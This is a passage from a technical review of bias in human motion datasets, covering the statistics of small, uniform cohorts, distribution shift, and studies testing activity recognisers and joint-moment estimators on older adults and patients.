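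The claim is more convincing for culture. The participants had backgrounds in East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America, and this affected how they moved. Several with East Asian backgrounds tended to stand further apart, while some others used larger gestures. For a dataset about communication, this variety may matter more than variety in age.

The participants weighed 55 to 93 kilograms and were 165 to 185 centimetres tall, but these ranges don't show whether any of them were obese. The heaviest person's BMI could be anywhere from 27, which is below the threshold for obesity, to 34, which is above it, depending on their height. A table listing each participant's age, sex, height, weight and any condition that affects movement would answer such questions, though in a group this small it might also make people identifiable.

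### Very large collections

Some recent collections are thousands of times larger than these laboratory datasets, but their size doesn't show who is in them. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released part of Human-1M, a collection of first-person video with head and hand tracking, intended for training robots. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the release as a tenth of a million-hour collection that the company holds. The article covers the video, tracking and written annotations, but doesn't give the ages, body sizes, disabilities or pregnancies of the people who wore the cameras. Nvidia may have recorded these details.

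*Egocentric-100K*, from the company Build AI, is about as large as Nvidia's release, with 100,405 hours of manual work filmed by cameras on workers' heads. At an average of 7.06 hours per worker, that implies about 14,200 people, more than 14 times as many as in all the motion-capture datasets that Yu and colleagues surveyed. The published statistics include the number of frames, the resolution and the type of camera, but not the workers' age, sex or body size. People who do manual work for a living are rarely frail or over 80, so more hours from the same workplaces would add few such people.

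A large collection can include such information. *OmniHM 5M* gives the age, height, weight and gender of the person in each clip, with ages from 5 to 70 and weights from 16 to 98 kilograms. Researchers can use labels like these to count the clips of people over 65 or test a model on those clips separately. They can also see that the collection has nobody over 70, whereas all of Ustad and colleagues' participants were over 70.

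### Why the volunteers are so alike

Most datasets were not designed to represent the population. Ray and colleagues explain that the usual aim is to show that a method can recognise certain activities using data from certain sensors. Any cooperative volunteers will do for this, and the easiest to find are often on campus. Lin and colleagues, for instance, recorded DUET at three places on the Carnegie Mellon campus. Researchers have also tended to assume that a system trained on younger adults would work well enough for older ones.

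Recording older people or patients takes more effort. *Human Locomotion Databases* lists experimental, privacy and safety constraints among the difficulties of collecting data from patients. A treadmill, a staircase or a deliberate push that poses little risk to a student may be dangerous for someone with brittle bones. Laboratories therefore often exclude people who are unsteady or in pain, as several of the studies of ageing and disease did. Some activities are awkward to record at any age. Only one of the 58 studies that Ray and colleagues reviewed covered bathing, which requires a bathroom, a waterproof sensor and a volunteer willing to be recorded.

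Fatigue limits how much data participants can provide. For DUET, each pair performed each of the 12 interactions 40 times, turning slightly after every repetition and resting for two minutes between interactions. That made 480 repetitions per pair at each location. Healthy people in their twenties can manage this, but many frail people couldn't. Shorter sessions would produce fewer examples, as happened with Weigend and colleagues' stroke survivors.

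Shared benchmarks then keep researchers using recordings of the same volunteers. Ray and colleagues note that the field strongly encourages researchers to test new methods on existing datasets, so that others can compare and reproduce the results. To include older adults, a research team would usually have to recruit them, record them and label the recordings by hand, which takes time and money. A team with a new algorithm can publish without doing this, and its results will be easier to compare with earlier ones if it uses the same recordings of young volunteers.

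## Why a small, uniform cohort misleads: the statistics

A motion dataset can contain thousands of windows from only a few people. The smartphone recordings that Saeb and colleagues analysed, for example, contain 10,299 windows from 30 people, about 343 each. The number of people usually matters far more than the number of windows for judging how well a model will work on someone new.

### Counting people instead of windows

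Two windows from one person tend to be alike, because they come from the same body with the same habits. Suppose researchers want the average of some quantity, such as step time or how often a model's label is right, over N people with m windows each. Let σ² be the quantity's total variance and ρ the share of it that comes from differences between people. This share is also the correlation between two windows from the same person. Differences between people average out over N people, while differences between one person's windows average out over all Nm windows:

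Variance of the average = ρσ²/N + (1 − ρ)σ²/(Nm) = (σ²/Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians use the same formula, because neighbours in a household survey also resemble each other. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, trace the name "design effect", for the factor in square brackets, to Kish in 1965. Dividing the number of windows by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent windows that would give an equally precise average:

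Effective sample size = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 people, 300 windows each and ρ = 0.5, this is 9,000 / 150.5, or about 60.

| Recording (ρ = 0.5) | Windows | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 people, 300 windows each | 9,000 | 60 |
| 30 people, 3,000 windows each | 90,000 | 60 |
| 60 people, 300 windows each | 18,000 | 120 |
| 300 people, 30 windows each | 9,000 | 581 |

The effective sample size can't exceed N/ρ, however long each person wears the sensor. The ρ of 0.5 is only an illustration, and ρ differs between quantities. Kalton and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.05 as typical of many survey questions. Windows from one body are probably more alike than answers from one neighbourhood, but even at 0.05 the 9,000 windows would count as only about 564 independent windows.

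Cutting a recording into overlapping windows makes the problem worse. Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, used recordings of 17 people doing fitness exercises. If a new five-second window starts every 0.2 seconds, each window shares 4.8 seconds with the one before. For the two most accurate types of model, a random split inflated the F1 score by about 10% without overlap and 16% with it. Overlapping windows did not improve results on people left out of training.

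Including more people does reduce the error. When Saeb and colleagues trained a model on half of the people and tested it on the other half, the error fell from 27% with two people in total to 9% with 30.

Max Little, who reviewed that study, doubted that one person's measurements depend on each other. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, he cites speech data from people with Parkinson's disease, where the correlation between one measurement and the next within a person averaged only 0.06. That correlation is different from ρ, which is large when averages differ widely between people, even if each person's measurements vary randomly around their own average. For the feature Little plotted, every person's values differed significantly from everyone else's.

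### The chance of missing a group

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a randomly chosen person is outside it with probability 1 − p. A random sample of n people therefore includes no one from the group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 10% of the population and a sample of 10 people, that probability is about 35%.

| Group's share of the population | 10 people | 30 people | 100 people |
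| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 10% of the population, researchers need 29 people. For a group that makes up 1%, they need 299. Even then, one person would not represent a group as varied as stroke patients well.

These figures are for random samples, but most motion datasets use convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to recruit. In that case, p is the group's share of the people who volunteer and pass the screening. If members of a 10% group are a tenth as likely as others to take part, their share of the volunteers is about 1.1%, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 270 people instead of 29. If the study excludes everyone who has pain when walking, p is 0 for that group, and no sample size will include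 them. A larger sample then gives more precise estimates, but only for the people the study allows in.

### What a leave-one-subject-out score estimates

A leave-one-subject-out test can't reveal this problem, and the proof is short. Let Z₁, …, Z_N be the recordings of N people drawn independently from the source group S. Write e(A, z) for the error on person z of a model trained on the people in A. The leave-one-subject-out score is the average of N terms:

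L = (1/N) × [e(everyone but Z₁, Z₁) + … + e(everyone but Z_N, Z_N)]

In each term, the test person is a random member of S, independent of the N − 1 people in the training set. All the terms therefore have the same expected value, and so does their average:

E[L] = expected error on a new person from S, after training on N − 1 people from S

The target group does not appear in this equation. Two models with the same error on S get the same expected score, even if one has an error of 10% on frail people and the other 60%. In their reply to Little, Saeb and colleagues state that the volunteers must be a random sample of the target group for the score to apply to it.

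The test also keeps all other recording conditions the same, which *Human activity recognition from skeleton poses* (2019) lists as the instructions, objects, hardware, sensor position and background.

Even for the source group, the score is less certain than it may appear. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, for ordinary linear regression, repeatedly holding out part of the data estimates the average error of models that are each trained on a different sample from the same population, rather than the error of the model in hand. The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow, because each observation is used for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 observations, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

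Researchers disagree about how many people to leave out at once. In his exchange with Little, Varoquaux advises against leaving out just one and recommends test sets of 10 to 20% of the data. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) prove that the number of equal parts the data is split into has little effect on the variance of the score, and that under reasonable conditions leaving out one observation gives the smallest variance. Their proof assumes independent observations, so in movement data all of one person's recordings would have to count as a single observation. With either approach, the test set still contains only people from the source group.

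### How a good average hides a bad group

The error on a mixed population is a weighted sum of the errors on its groups:

Target error = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k

Here R is a group's error and w is its share of the test windows. Suppose each person contributes the same number of windows and a model has the following errors.

| Group | Error | Share of all users | Share of care-home residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
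| Under 65 | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| 65 or over, walks unaided | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 65 or over, uses a walker | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| **Whole population** | | **7.75%** | **27.5%** |

The model is about 92% accurate across all users, but it is wrong nearly half the time for people with walkers. Its average error more than triples in the care home, even though the model and the error for each group stay the same. A test on volunteers under 65 would have shown an error of 5%.

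Reporting each group's error separately avoids this if someone has thought of the right groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that automatically searches for badly affected subgroups. An expert first sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest rise in error worth finding. The search still needs enough people, because a 5% subgroup in a test set of 40 is only two people.

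### New signals and new meanings

A model can fail on a new group because the group produces signals that were rare in training, or because a familiar signal means something different. If x is the signal in a window and y is the correct label, the first case is covariate shift, where P(x), the mix of signals, changes but P(y|x), the chance of each label given the signal, stays the same. The second is concept shift, where P(y|x) changes.

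*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025) gives older adults' slower walking as an example of covariate shift. This is correct only if the signal of slow walking indicates walking in both groups. When a sensor on the lower back records little movement, a young person is usually standing, perhaps shuffling forward in a queue, but a frail person may produce much the same signal by walking slowly across a room. A model trained on young people will learn to label this signal as standing.

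| Windows | Young: share | Young: error | Frail: share | Frail: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear signal | 80% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Little movement | 20% | 5% | 50% | 60% |
| **All** | | **2.6%** | | **31%** |

In this invented example, the error rises by 28.4 percentage points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* gives a formula for dividing such a rise between the two kinds of shift. If frail people produced more low-movement windows but these meant the same as in young people, the error would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.5%. The new mix of signals therefore accounts for 0.9 points, and the change in what low-movement windows mean accounts for 27.5. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides such rises in a similar way, by comparing the two groups' errors over the same mix of inputs.

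The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Recording young people walking slowly would help with unfamiliar signals, but it wouldn't teach the model what low-movement windows usually mean in frail people. That requires labelled recordings of frail people, or another sensor, perhaps on the foot, that can distinguish the two activities. In frail people's walking, P(x) and P(y|x) probably both change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) set such cases aside in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* because they considered them rare and too hard to solve.

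### A limit on the error in a new group

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error for two-way decisions, such as walking or standing. For a model h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's errors on the source and target groups.
- d(S, T) measures how much the signals differ. Any two models of the same type as h will disagree on some share of the source windows and some share of the target windows. The largest gap between these shares, over all pairs of models, is ½d.
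- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model of this type can achieve. It is large when the same signal means different things in the two groups.

The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ. On the target group, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. This disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the rate on the source group, which is at most the sum of the two models' errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating d from limited data.

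In the example of frail walkers, ε_S is 0.026. Two models that differ only on low-movement windows disagree on 20% of young people's windows and 50% of frail people's, so ½d is at least 0.30. If no model can do better on clear windows, λ is 0.026 + 0.31, or about 0.34, because labelling low-movement windows as walking would give a higher combined error. The bound is therefore at least 0.66, compared with a true error of 0.31 and an error of 0.50 from tossing a coin.

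The bound is similarly unhelpful on real data. For two of the pairs of product-review categories that Ben-David and colleagues tested, their estimate of the distance alone was well above 0.5. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, measured how easily a simple classifier could tell which of two datasets a window came from. The average score was 0.781 for datasets with different people, phones and protocols but roughly the same phone position. They describe this score both as an accuracy, which would make ½d about 0.56, and as a rescaled distance, which would make it about 0.78. Either value puts the bound above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, before the other terms are added.

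The remaining term, λ, depends on labels from the target group. Anyone with enough of those could measure the model's error directly. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none had been calculated in full in its original paper. They calculated four on image tasks. All four bounds allowed an error above 100% until the researchers tightened them using part of the training data. Researchers mostly use such bounds to design domain adaptation methods, which adjust a model to a new group.

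Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used unlabelled target data to obtain more useful limits on a model's error. They trained a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible on the target data while agreeing with it on the source data. Their guarantee requires an extra condition, which held in practically all their tests. Some condition like this is unavoidable, because no one can tell from unlabelled recordings alone whether the correct label for a familiar signal has changed.

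### Separating the people from the recording

Measuring the error on labelled recordings from both groups avoids these theoretical problems, but the recordings may differ in more than the people.

| Confounder | How it can look like an effect of the group |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor | Different devices record the same movement differently |
| Placement | One group wears the sensor on the waist, the other in a pocket |
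| Protocol | One group follows a script, the other moves freely at home |
| Laboratory | Floors, calibration and data processing differ |
| Labelling | Raters use different rules for when shuffling counts as walking |

Phone position can have a large effect. When Napoli and Borin compared recordings of the same people with the phone in different positions, the separability score averaged 0.912, versus 0.781 for recordings with different people, phones and protocols. The comparison rests on only ten pairs of datasets, and recordings that are easy to tell apart don't necessarily make a model less accurate. Still, the result shows that a cross-dataset test can reflect where people wore the phone as much as who they were.

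A subject-wise split doesn't remove confounding. Little gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on healthy volunteers who are all younger than the patients. The model could learn to detect age instead of disease and still score well on new people recruited in the same way.

The best remedy is for each laboratory to record both groups with the same devices, placement, protocol and raters. Suppose a model trained on young adults in laboratory A has these errors on new people:

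| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young adults | 10% | 20% |
| Older adults | 18% | 28% |

Comparing young adults in laboratory A with older adults in laboratory B would suggest a generalisation gap of 18 points. The gap is 8 points within either laboratory, and the other 10 come from the change of laboratory. If the gap had been 8 points in one laboratory and 2 in the other, the effect of age would depend on how the laboratory made the recordings.

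When researchers can't make new recordings, they can sometimes select from existing ones. Varoquaux describes a study that predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, so the researchers tested the model on a subset in which age and movement were uncorrelated. Researchers could similarly match young and old walkers by speed, but this discards data and may remove part of the effect of age.

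### A group score from five people

Even a well-designed comparison provides little evidence if one group is tiny. In *A compact sequence encoding scheme for online human activity recognition* (2020), a leave-one-subject-out test on six people gave an average accuracy of 81%, but individual results ranged from 66% to 90%. That range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points.

Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% across five older adults, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is 10/√5, or 4.5 points. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about 68% to 92%. Recording each person for longer would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from which five people took part.

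The gap between two groups is uncertain for the same reason. If the comparison group has 20 young adults with the same spread, the margin of error on the gap is about 10 points, so a measured gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 4 points.

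## Activity recognisers trained on one group and tested on another

Several teams have trained activity recognisers on young adults and tested them on older adults, and a few have trained them on healthy people and tested them on patients. The drop in performance ranges from about 2 points out of 100 to complete failure, but the largest drops come from comparisons in which the sensors, tasks or labels changed as well as the people.

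### From younger adults to people over 70

Ustad and colleagues tested an existing model on the 18 people aged 70 to 95 whom they had recorded in and around their homes. The model had been trained on 22 healthy adults. Both groups wore the same kind of accelerometer on the thigh and lower back, and their activities were labelled from video, which keeps many recording differences out of the comparison. Ustad and colleagues call the 22 adults young, though their average age was 39.

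The model labelled 91% of the older adults' recordings correctly. The researchers then trained a second model on both groups, leaving out one person at a time for testing, and its accuracy on the older adults was 94%. Accuracy rose most for the five participants who used walking aids. Four used a walker whenever they walked, and one used walking sticks outdoors.

| Share correctly recognised | No aid, trained on younger adults | No aid, trained on both groups | Aid, trained on younger adults | Aid, trained on both groups |
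| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | 92% | 96% | 77% | 93% |
| Standing | 94% | 88% | 92% | 85% |
| Sitting | 97% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Lying | 83% | 99% | 68% | 91% |
| **Overall accuracy** | **92%** | **95%** | **87%** | **93%** |

The first model's main mistake was to label walking as standing. If someone walked for an hour with a walker, the model would recognise only about 46 minutes of it. Slow steps with a walker may produce signals much like those of a younger person standing. The second model, trained on both groups, recognised more of the walking but labelled more of the standing as walking.

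The first model also labelled over 20% of lying as sitting, typically when someone lay on a sofa with their head on the armrest, which left their upper body at an angle. Lying made up only 9% of the recordings, so this mistake lowered overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

The first model also mislabelled 100 seconds of one participant's walking as cycling, although nobody in the study cycled. The participant was using a walker, and Ustad and colleagues suspect that the forward lean and slow steps resembled a cyclist's posture and pedalling. The second model labelled the same stretch correctly.

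Five people are too few to establish how well either model works for users of walking aids. The 95% confidence interval for the share of their walking that the first model recognised is 66% to 89%, and for lying it is 0 to 100%. The aid users were also older on average (86, compared with 77 for the other participants), so the study can't separate the effect of the aid from that of age or frailty.

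It also cannot show that the second model improved because the extra people were old, since that model learned from 39 people instead of 22 and the researchers changed some of its settings. Adding 17 young adults instead might also have helped, though they probably would not have taught the model about walkers.

These results don't give a precise generalisation gap either, because an earlier test on healthy adults, which found 96% accuracy, included running and cycling. Bicer, Pope and colleagues (2026) compared the groups more directly in *Neural Network-Based Granular Activity Recognition from Accelerometers*, using the same two sets of recordings. Their recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier readings, labels each reading instead of each five-second window.

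The network trained only on the younger group had a weighted F1 score (an average in which common activities count for more) of 0.95 on younger people outside the training data and 0.93 on the older adults. Training on both groups raised the older adults' score to 0.97 and hardly changed the younger group's.

The gap of 0.02 may slightly understate the real one. Twenty-two versions of the network voted on each label for the older adults, which usually improves accuracy, whereas a single version labelled each younger person. The study also reuses the same 18 older adults, so it doesn't show whether the gap would be as small for other older adults.

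### When the recordings differ as well

Allahbakhshi and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Transferability of Physical Activity Type Detection Models*, recorded a larger sample of 33 younger adults and 30 healthy adults over 65. Each person wore five devices: one on each hip, one at the knee, one on the chest and one in a pocket. The models had to distinguish lying, sitting, standing, running, walking on level ground and walking on a slope.

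Both groups followed the same outdoor script. They also recorded "real-life" activities, but under different rules. The younger adults chose where to go and labelled their own data with a phone app. The older adults stayed in a set area while an observer followed them and labelled their data.

On the scripted recordings, adding older adults to the training data raised accuracy on older adults by 4 points. The gain grew to 10 points when the researchers trained on both scripted and real-life recordings, and to 16 points when they tested on real-life recordings alone. The model trained only on younger adults was then being tested on a different kind of outing from the one it was trained on, so Allahbakhshi and colleagues attribute its errors to the change of setting as well as to age.

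Their results from the knee sensor, again on the scripted recordings, suggest that the number of people in the training data also matters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger adults | New younger adults | 82% |
| Younger adults | Older adults | 76% |
| Older adults | New older adults | 77% |
| Both groups | New older adults | 81% |

The generalisation gap here is 6 points. Training on older adults instead of younger ones recovered only 1 point, while training on both groups, which roughly doubled the number of people, recovered 5. The older adults seem to have been harder to classify whichever group the model was trained on. Some of them ran so slowly that the models confused their running with walking, which didn't happen with the younger group.

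Fatima found a much larger gap in a much smaller test, with only four people. Fatima trained a network on smartwatch data from the young ExtraSensory volunteers and tested it on two people held out from the same dataset and two older adults who wore a watch for a week. Accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower for the older pair. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

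The labels also came from different sources. The younger people reported their own activities, while a thigh sensor labelled the older pair's, and Fatima had to count the sensor's fast-stepping category as running. Two people in each group are too few to estimate the gap, though the result is a reason to collect more data. Other studies have had even fewer people from the target group. *Accurate Monitoring of 24-h Real-World Movement Behavior in People with Cerebral Palsy*, for example, recruited 14 typically developed adults and one adult with cerebral palsy.

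### Parkinson's disease and the orientation of the sensor

In *Using Mobile Phones for Activity Recognition in Parkinson's Patients* (2012), Albert, Toledo and colleagues asked 18 healthy people and eight people with mild to moderate Parkinson's disease to carry a phone in a front pocket. Because a phone can go into a pocket upside down or back to front, the researchers added copies of each recording with the axes flipped to represent all four positions. Their models labelled ten-second clips as walking, standing, sitting, standing with the phone in the hand, or not wearing the phone (leaving it on a table).

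| Trained on | Tested on | All activities | Walking | Phone on a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 healthy people | The healthy person left out | 86% | 99% | 96% |
| 18 healthy people | Eight patients | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Seven patients | The patient left out | 75% | 83% | 73% |

The gap was 26 points overall and 39 points for walking. Albert and colleagues observed that the patients' walking was often less regular, which could explain some of this. But the models also became much worse at recognising when the phone was lying on a table, so the recordings must also have differed in some way unrelated to how people moved. This comparison uses only about 50 separate clips from the patients' sessions.

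Age is another possible explanation. Thirteen of the healthy participants averaged 25 years old and the other five averaged 53, while the patients averaged 67. Even so, a recogniser trained on seven patients identified an eighth patient's activities better than one trained on 18 healthy people.

Sensor orientation is harder to correct when the data come from different laboratories. In a more recent experiment, researchers trained a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in a signal, on wrist and ankle accelerometer data from the healthy volunteers in PAMAP2. After reordering and flipping the sensor axes of the test data by hand to match PAMAP2, they tested the network on healthy people in another public dataset, MHEALTH, and on 14 people with Parkinson's disease who had stopped their medication the night before.

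| Tested on | Original training data | With randomly altered copies added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New people from PAMAP2 | 84% | 81% |
| Healthy people from MHEALTH | 48% | 87% |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 0% | 45% |

The researchers made the altered copies by rotating training windows at random, rescaling them slightly and adding noise. Rotation imitates a sensor worn at a different angle. Trained with these copies, the network worked as well on MHEALTH as on new people from PAMAP2, so the difference between the two healthy groups probably came more from the sensors than from how people moved.

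The network scored 0% because it labelled every window from the patients as lying down, which was not among their activities. We can learn little about Parkinson's disease from this score. The patients' accelerometers recorded in units of gravity, while the others used metres per second squared. If nobody converted the units, the patients' signals would have been about a tenth of the size the network expected, and might have looked like those of people lying still.

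The 45% is also a poor result. The patients' recordings covered only three of the activities the network knew, so always guessing the most common one would have been right at least a third of the time. Abnormal movement may partly explain this, but the tasks differed too. The researchers counted cutting food and drinking as sitting, and dressing and unpacking groceries as standing. A wrist sensor would record far more movement during these tasks than when someone sits or stands still.

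Sensor orientation can also create an apparent effect of age. In *Learning the Orientation of a Loosely-Fixed Wearable IMU Relative to the Body*, Del Rosario, Lovell and Redmond (2019) revisited their earlier finding that a model trained on young adults performed much worse on older ones. The 20 younger participants (average age 22) and 37 older participants (average age 84) carried a phone in a trouser pocket. The earlier model used the phone's tilt to judge whether someone was sitting or standing, which works only if the phone stays lined up with the thigh.

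The new method detects when the person is walking and stores the phone's average orientation during the walk as "upright". It then measures how far the phone has rotated from this position, so it doesn't matter how the phone went into the pocket. To test the method, the researchers mathematically rotated the recordings to imitate five ways of carrying the phone. Overall sensitivity was then about 85% for the model trained on young adults and tested on older adults, and about 83% for the reverse. Del Rosario and colleagues concluded that the earlier loss came from the tilt measurement.

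### Varying the sex and age of the training group

In *Dataset Bias in Human Activity Recognition*, Nair, Schmid and colleagues (2023) tested whether a more varied training group produces a better model. They repeatedly trained a network on four people from a dataset and tested it on the rest. One dataset, LARa, has 14 people doing warehouse work. The other, MotionSense, has 24 people doing activities such as walking, jogging and sitting with a phone in a front pocket.

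Both datasets include height and weight, but these correlated so closely with sex that Nair and colleagues varied only sex and age. Sixteen of the 17 women were in the shorter half of the participants, and 18 of the 21 men were in the taller half. The researchers split each dataset at its median age, which gave four groups: younger women, older women, younger men and older men.

Average accuracy rose and became more consistent as the training group became more varied, from four people of one type to one person of each of the four types. However, the weighted F1 score rose until the group contained three types, then fell when it contained all four. When the group contained two types, results were better in LARa if the types differed in both sex and age, but better in MotionSense if they differed in only one.

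Nair and colleagues recommend including people with extreme characteristics. Their results give this some support, but each person made up a quarter of the training group, so one unusual walker could have a large effect. LARa allows only two groups of four people of the same type. "Older" meant above the median age, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with frail people.

### Detecting footfalls and disturbances in walking

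Some recent studies test models that detect single events within walking instead of labelling whole activities. In *From treadmill to outdoor overground walking*, Sansgiri, Matikainen-Tervola and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect when each foot is on the ground, using data from shoe sensors worn by 20 young adults on a treadmill. They then tested the networks on six older adults, drawn from a group with an average age of 76, both on a treadmill and outdoors.

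| Network | Young adults, treadmill | Older adults, treadmill | Older adults, level path | Older adults, downhill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 0.991 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.881 |
| Fully connected | 0.987 | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.870 |
| Recurrent | 0.994 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.759 |

All the figures are F1 scores. The recurrent network scored highest on young adults and lowest on older ones, so choosing a network by its score on young adults would have meant picking the worst one for older adults. Sansgiri and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network fitted the training data too closely. Bicer and colleagues' best model was also recurrent, so recurrent networks don't always transfer badly.

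On the treadmill, the convolutional network's score was 0.041 lower for older adults than for young ones. Age may account for little of this difference. The two groups wore different makes of sensor, and the correct timings came from pressure-sensing insoles for the young adults but from hand-marked motion capture for the older ones. Repeated tests on the young adults also gave scores within 0.001 of each other, which is surprisingly close if each test used different people. If the same young adults were in both the training and test data, the score would have dropped somewhat for any new people, whatever their age.

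The effect of terrain is clearer, because the same older adults walked in every condition. The convolutional network's score was 0.069 lower on a downhill path than on the treadmill, a larger difference than the one between the age groups on the treadmill. Further training on other older adults' walking raised the scores, but the score for downhill walking was still the lowest, at 0.912.

In *Algorithm to detect gait perturbations*, Feld, Koschate-Storm and colleagues tested a network on 28 people, with an average age of 74, who had recently gone to an emergency department after a fall. The participants walked on a treadmill that disturbed their steps without warning. In an earlier study at the same university, *Comparison of machine learning approaches for near-fall-detection with motion sensors*, the treadmill could tilt or move forwards, backwards or sideways, and could disturb one leg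 or both.

The network's F1 score was 0.93 with a sensor on the lower back, but 0.82 with one at the ear because it missed 29% of the disturbances. These preliminary results are encouraging, since the disturbances also differed in timing and force from those used in training. But the training group included people aged 18 to 87 with a wide range of physical abilities, so this didn't test a model trained on a narrow group. We also can't calculate how the score changed between groups without a score for new people from the training group.

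### Why some gaps are larger than others

An average score can hide a large gap in a rare activity. Bicer and colleagues' network, trained on the younger group, recognised 80% of stair climbing and 75% of stair descent in younger people it hadn't been trained on. In the older adults, it recognised only 48% and 29%, and labelled over a third of stair descent as standing. Training on both groups raised the older adults' figures to 80% and 62%. Stairs had little effect on the weighted score because only 13 of the 18 older adults used them, for about four seconds at a time on average. Ustad and colleagues counted stairs as walking, so their results couldn't show this problem.

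Sensor position also changes the gap. Bicer and colleagues trained networks on the younger group's data from each sensor alone and from both together.

| Sensor | Weighted F1, new younger people | Weighted F1, older adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower back only | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Thigh only | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The back sensor showed no gap between the groups, but only because it worked poorly for both, especially for standing. With the thigh sensor alone, results varied greatly from one older adult to another. The two groups didn't do all the same activities, so small differences between the columns may not mean much. Fatima notes that standing and sitting were hard to recognise from a wrist sensor, even in the younger participants, because people do many things with their hands in both positions.

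Small gaps can also reflect how fit the older participants were. The older group in Sansgiri and colleagues' study walked outdoors at an average of 1.5 metres a second, which is fast even for young adults. Allahbakhshi and colleagues accepted only people who could walk and run without an aid. Ustad and colleagues' participants were all at least 70, but the model trained on younger adults was 5 points less accurate for those who used walking aids than for those who didn't.

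Activity recognisers can lose accuracy outside the laboratory even when the people stay the same. *In-lab versus at-home activity recognition in ambulatory subjects* describes recordings of people with incomplete spinal cord injuries in the laboratory and at home. Models trained and tested on laboratory recordings were right 91.6% of the time. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers trained the models on laboratory recordings and tested them on home recordings, and adding home recordings to the training data restored it. Allahbakhshi and colleagues saw a similar loss in both age groups when they trained models on scripted recordings and tested them on real-life ones.

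## Estimating joint angles and torques, and controlling exoskeletons

Some models estimate a joint's angle or moment (engineers often call a moment a torque) instead of labelling an activity. Clinicians could use these estimates to track a patient's walking without a motion-capture laboratory, and some exoskeletons use them to set how hard they push the wearer's legs.

### From sensor signals to angles and moments

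A typical network takes in a short stretch of signal and estimates a joint's angle or torque at the end of it. Toyoshima and colleagues used a single inertial sensor on the pelvis. Their network took in two seconds of data at a time, or 200 readings from each of six channels (three for acceleration and three for rotation), and estimated the current angles of both hips, knees and ankles.

The network can estimate the ankle's angle from a sensor on the pelvis only because each position of the leg tends to go with a certain movement of the pelvis during walking. It learns these pairings from the people in its training set. Someone who hikes the hip to make up for a stiff knee moves the pelvis differently, so the pairings may be wrong for that person.

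Moments are harder to estimate than angles because they also depend on the force of the ground on the foot, which inertial sensors don't measure. One way around this is to calibrate a model to each user, as most of the 46 studies that Gurchiek and colleagues reviewed did. But calibration usually requires a laboratory session, which many frail people would find difficult. A model for general use has to work on people whose data it wasn't trained on, and only 11 of those studies tested a method on more than ten people.

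### From an estimated moment to a push

Many exoskeletons apply a fixed pattern of force at set points in the gait cycle. This works for steady walking but not for shuffling around a kitchen. Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024), in *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, used the wearer's own joint moments instead. Muscles produce a moment at the hip whether a person is walking, squatting or catching their balance, so the controller doesn't need to recognise the activity first. Their device, which has motors at the hips and knees, works as follows:

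1. A network estimates the total moment at each joint, per kilogram of body mass, from sensors on the legs and in the shoes.
2. The controller subtracts the torque that the motor is already supplying, which leaves the wearer's own moment.
3. It takes 20% of this moment at the hip and 15% at the knee.
4. It waits 100 milliseconds at the hip and 50 at the knee. The extra wait at the hip helps the motor do more useful work.
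5. It smooths the result, which adds another 25 milliseconds.
6. It limits the torque to 15 newton-metres (Nm).

If a 70 kg person produces a hip moment of 0.9 Nm/kg, or 63 Nm, the motor adds 20% of that (12.6 Nm) about an eighth of a second later.

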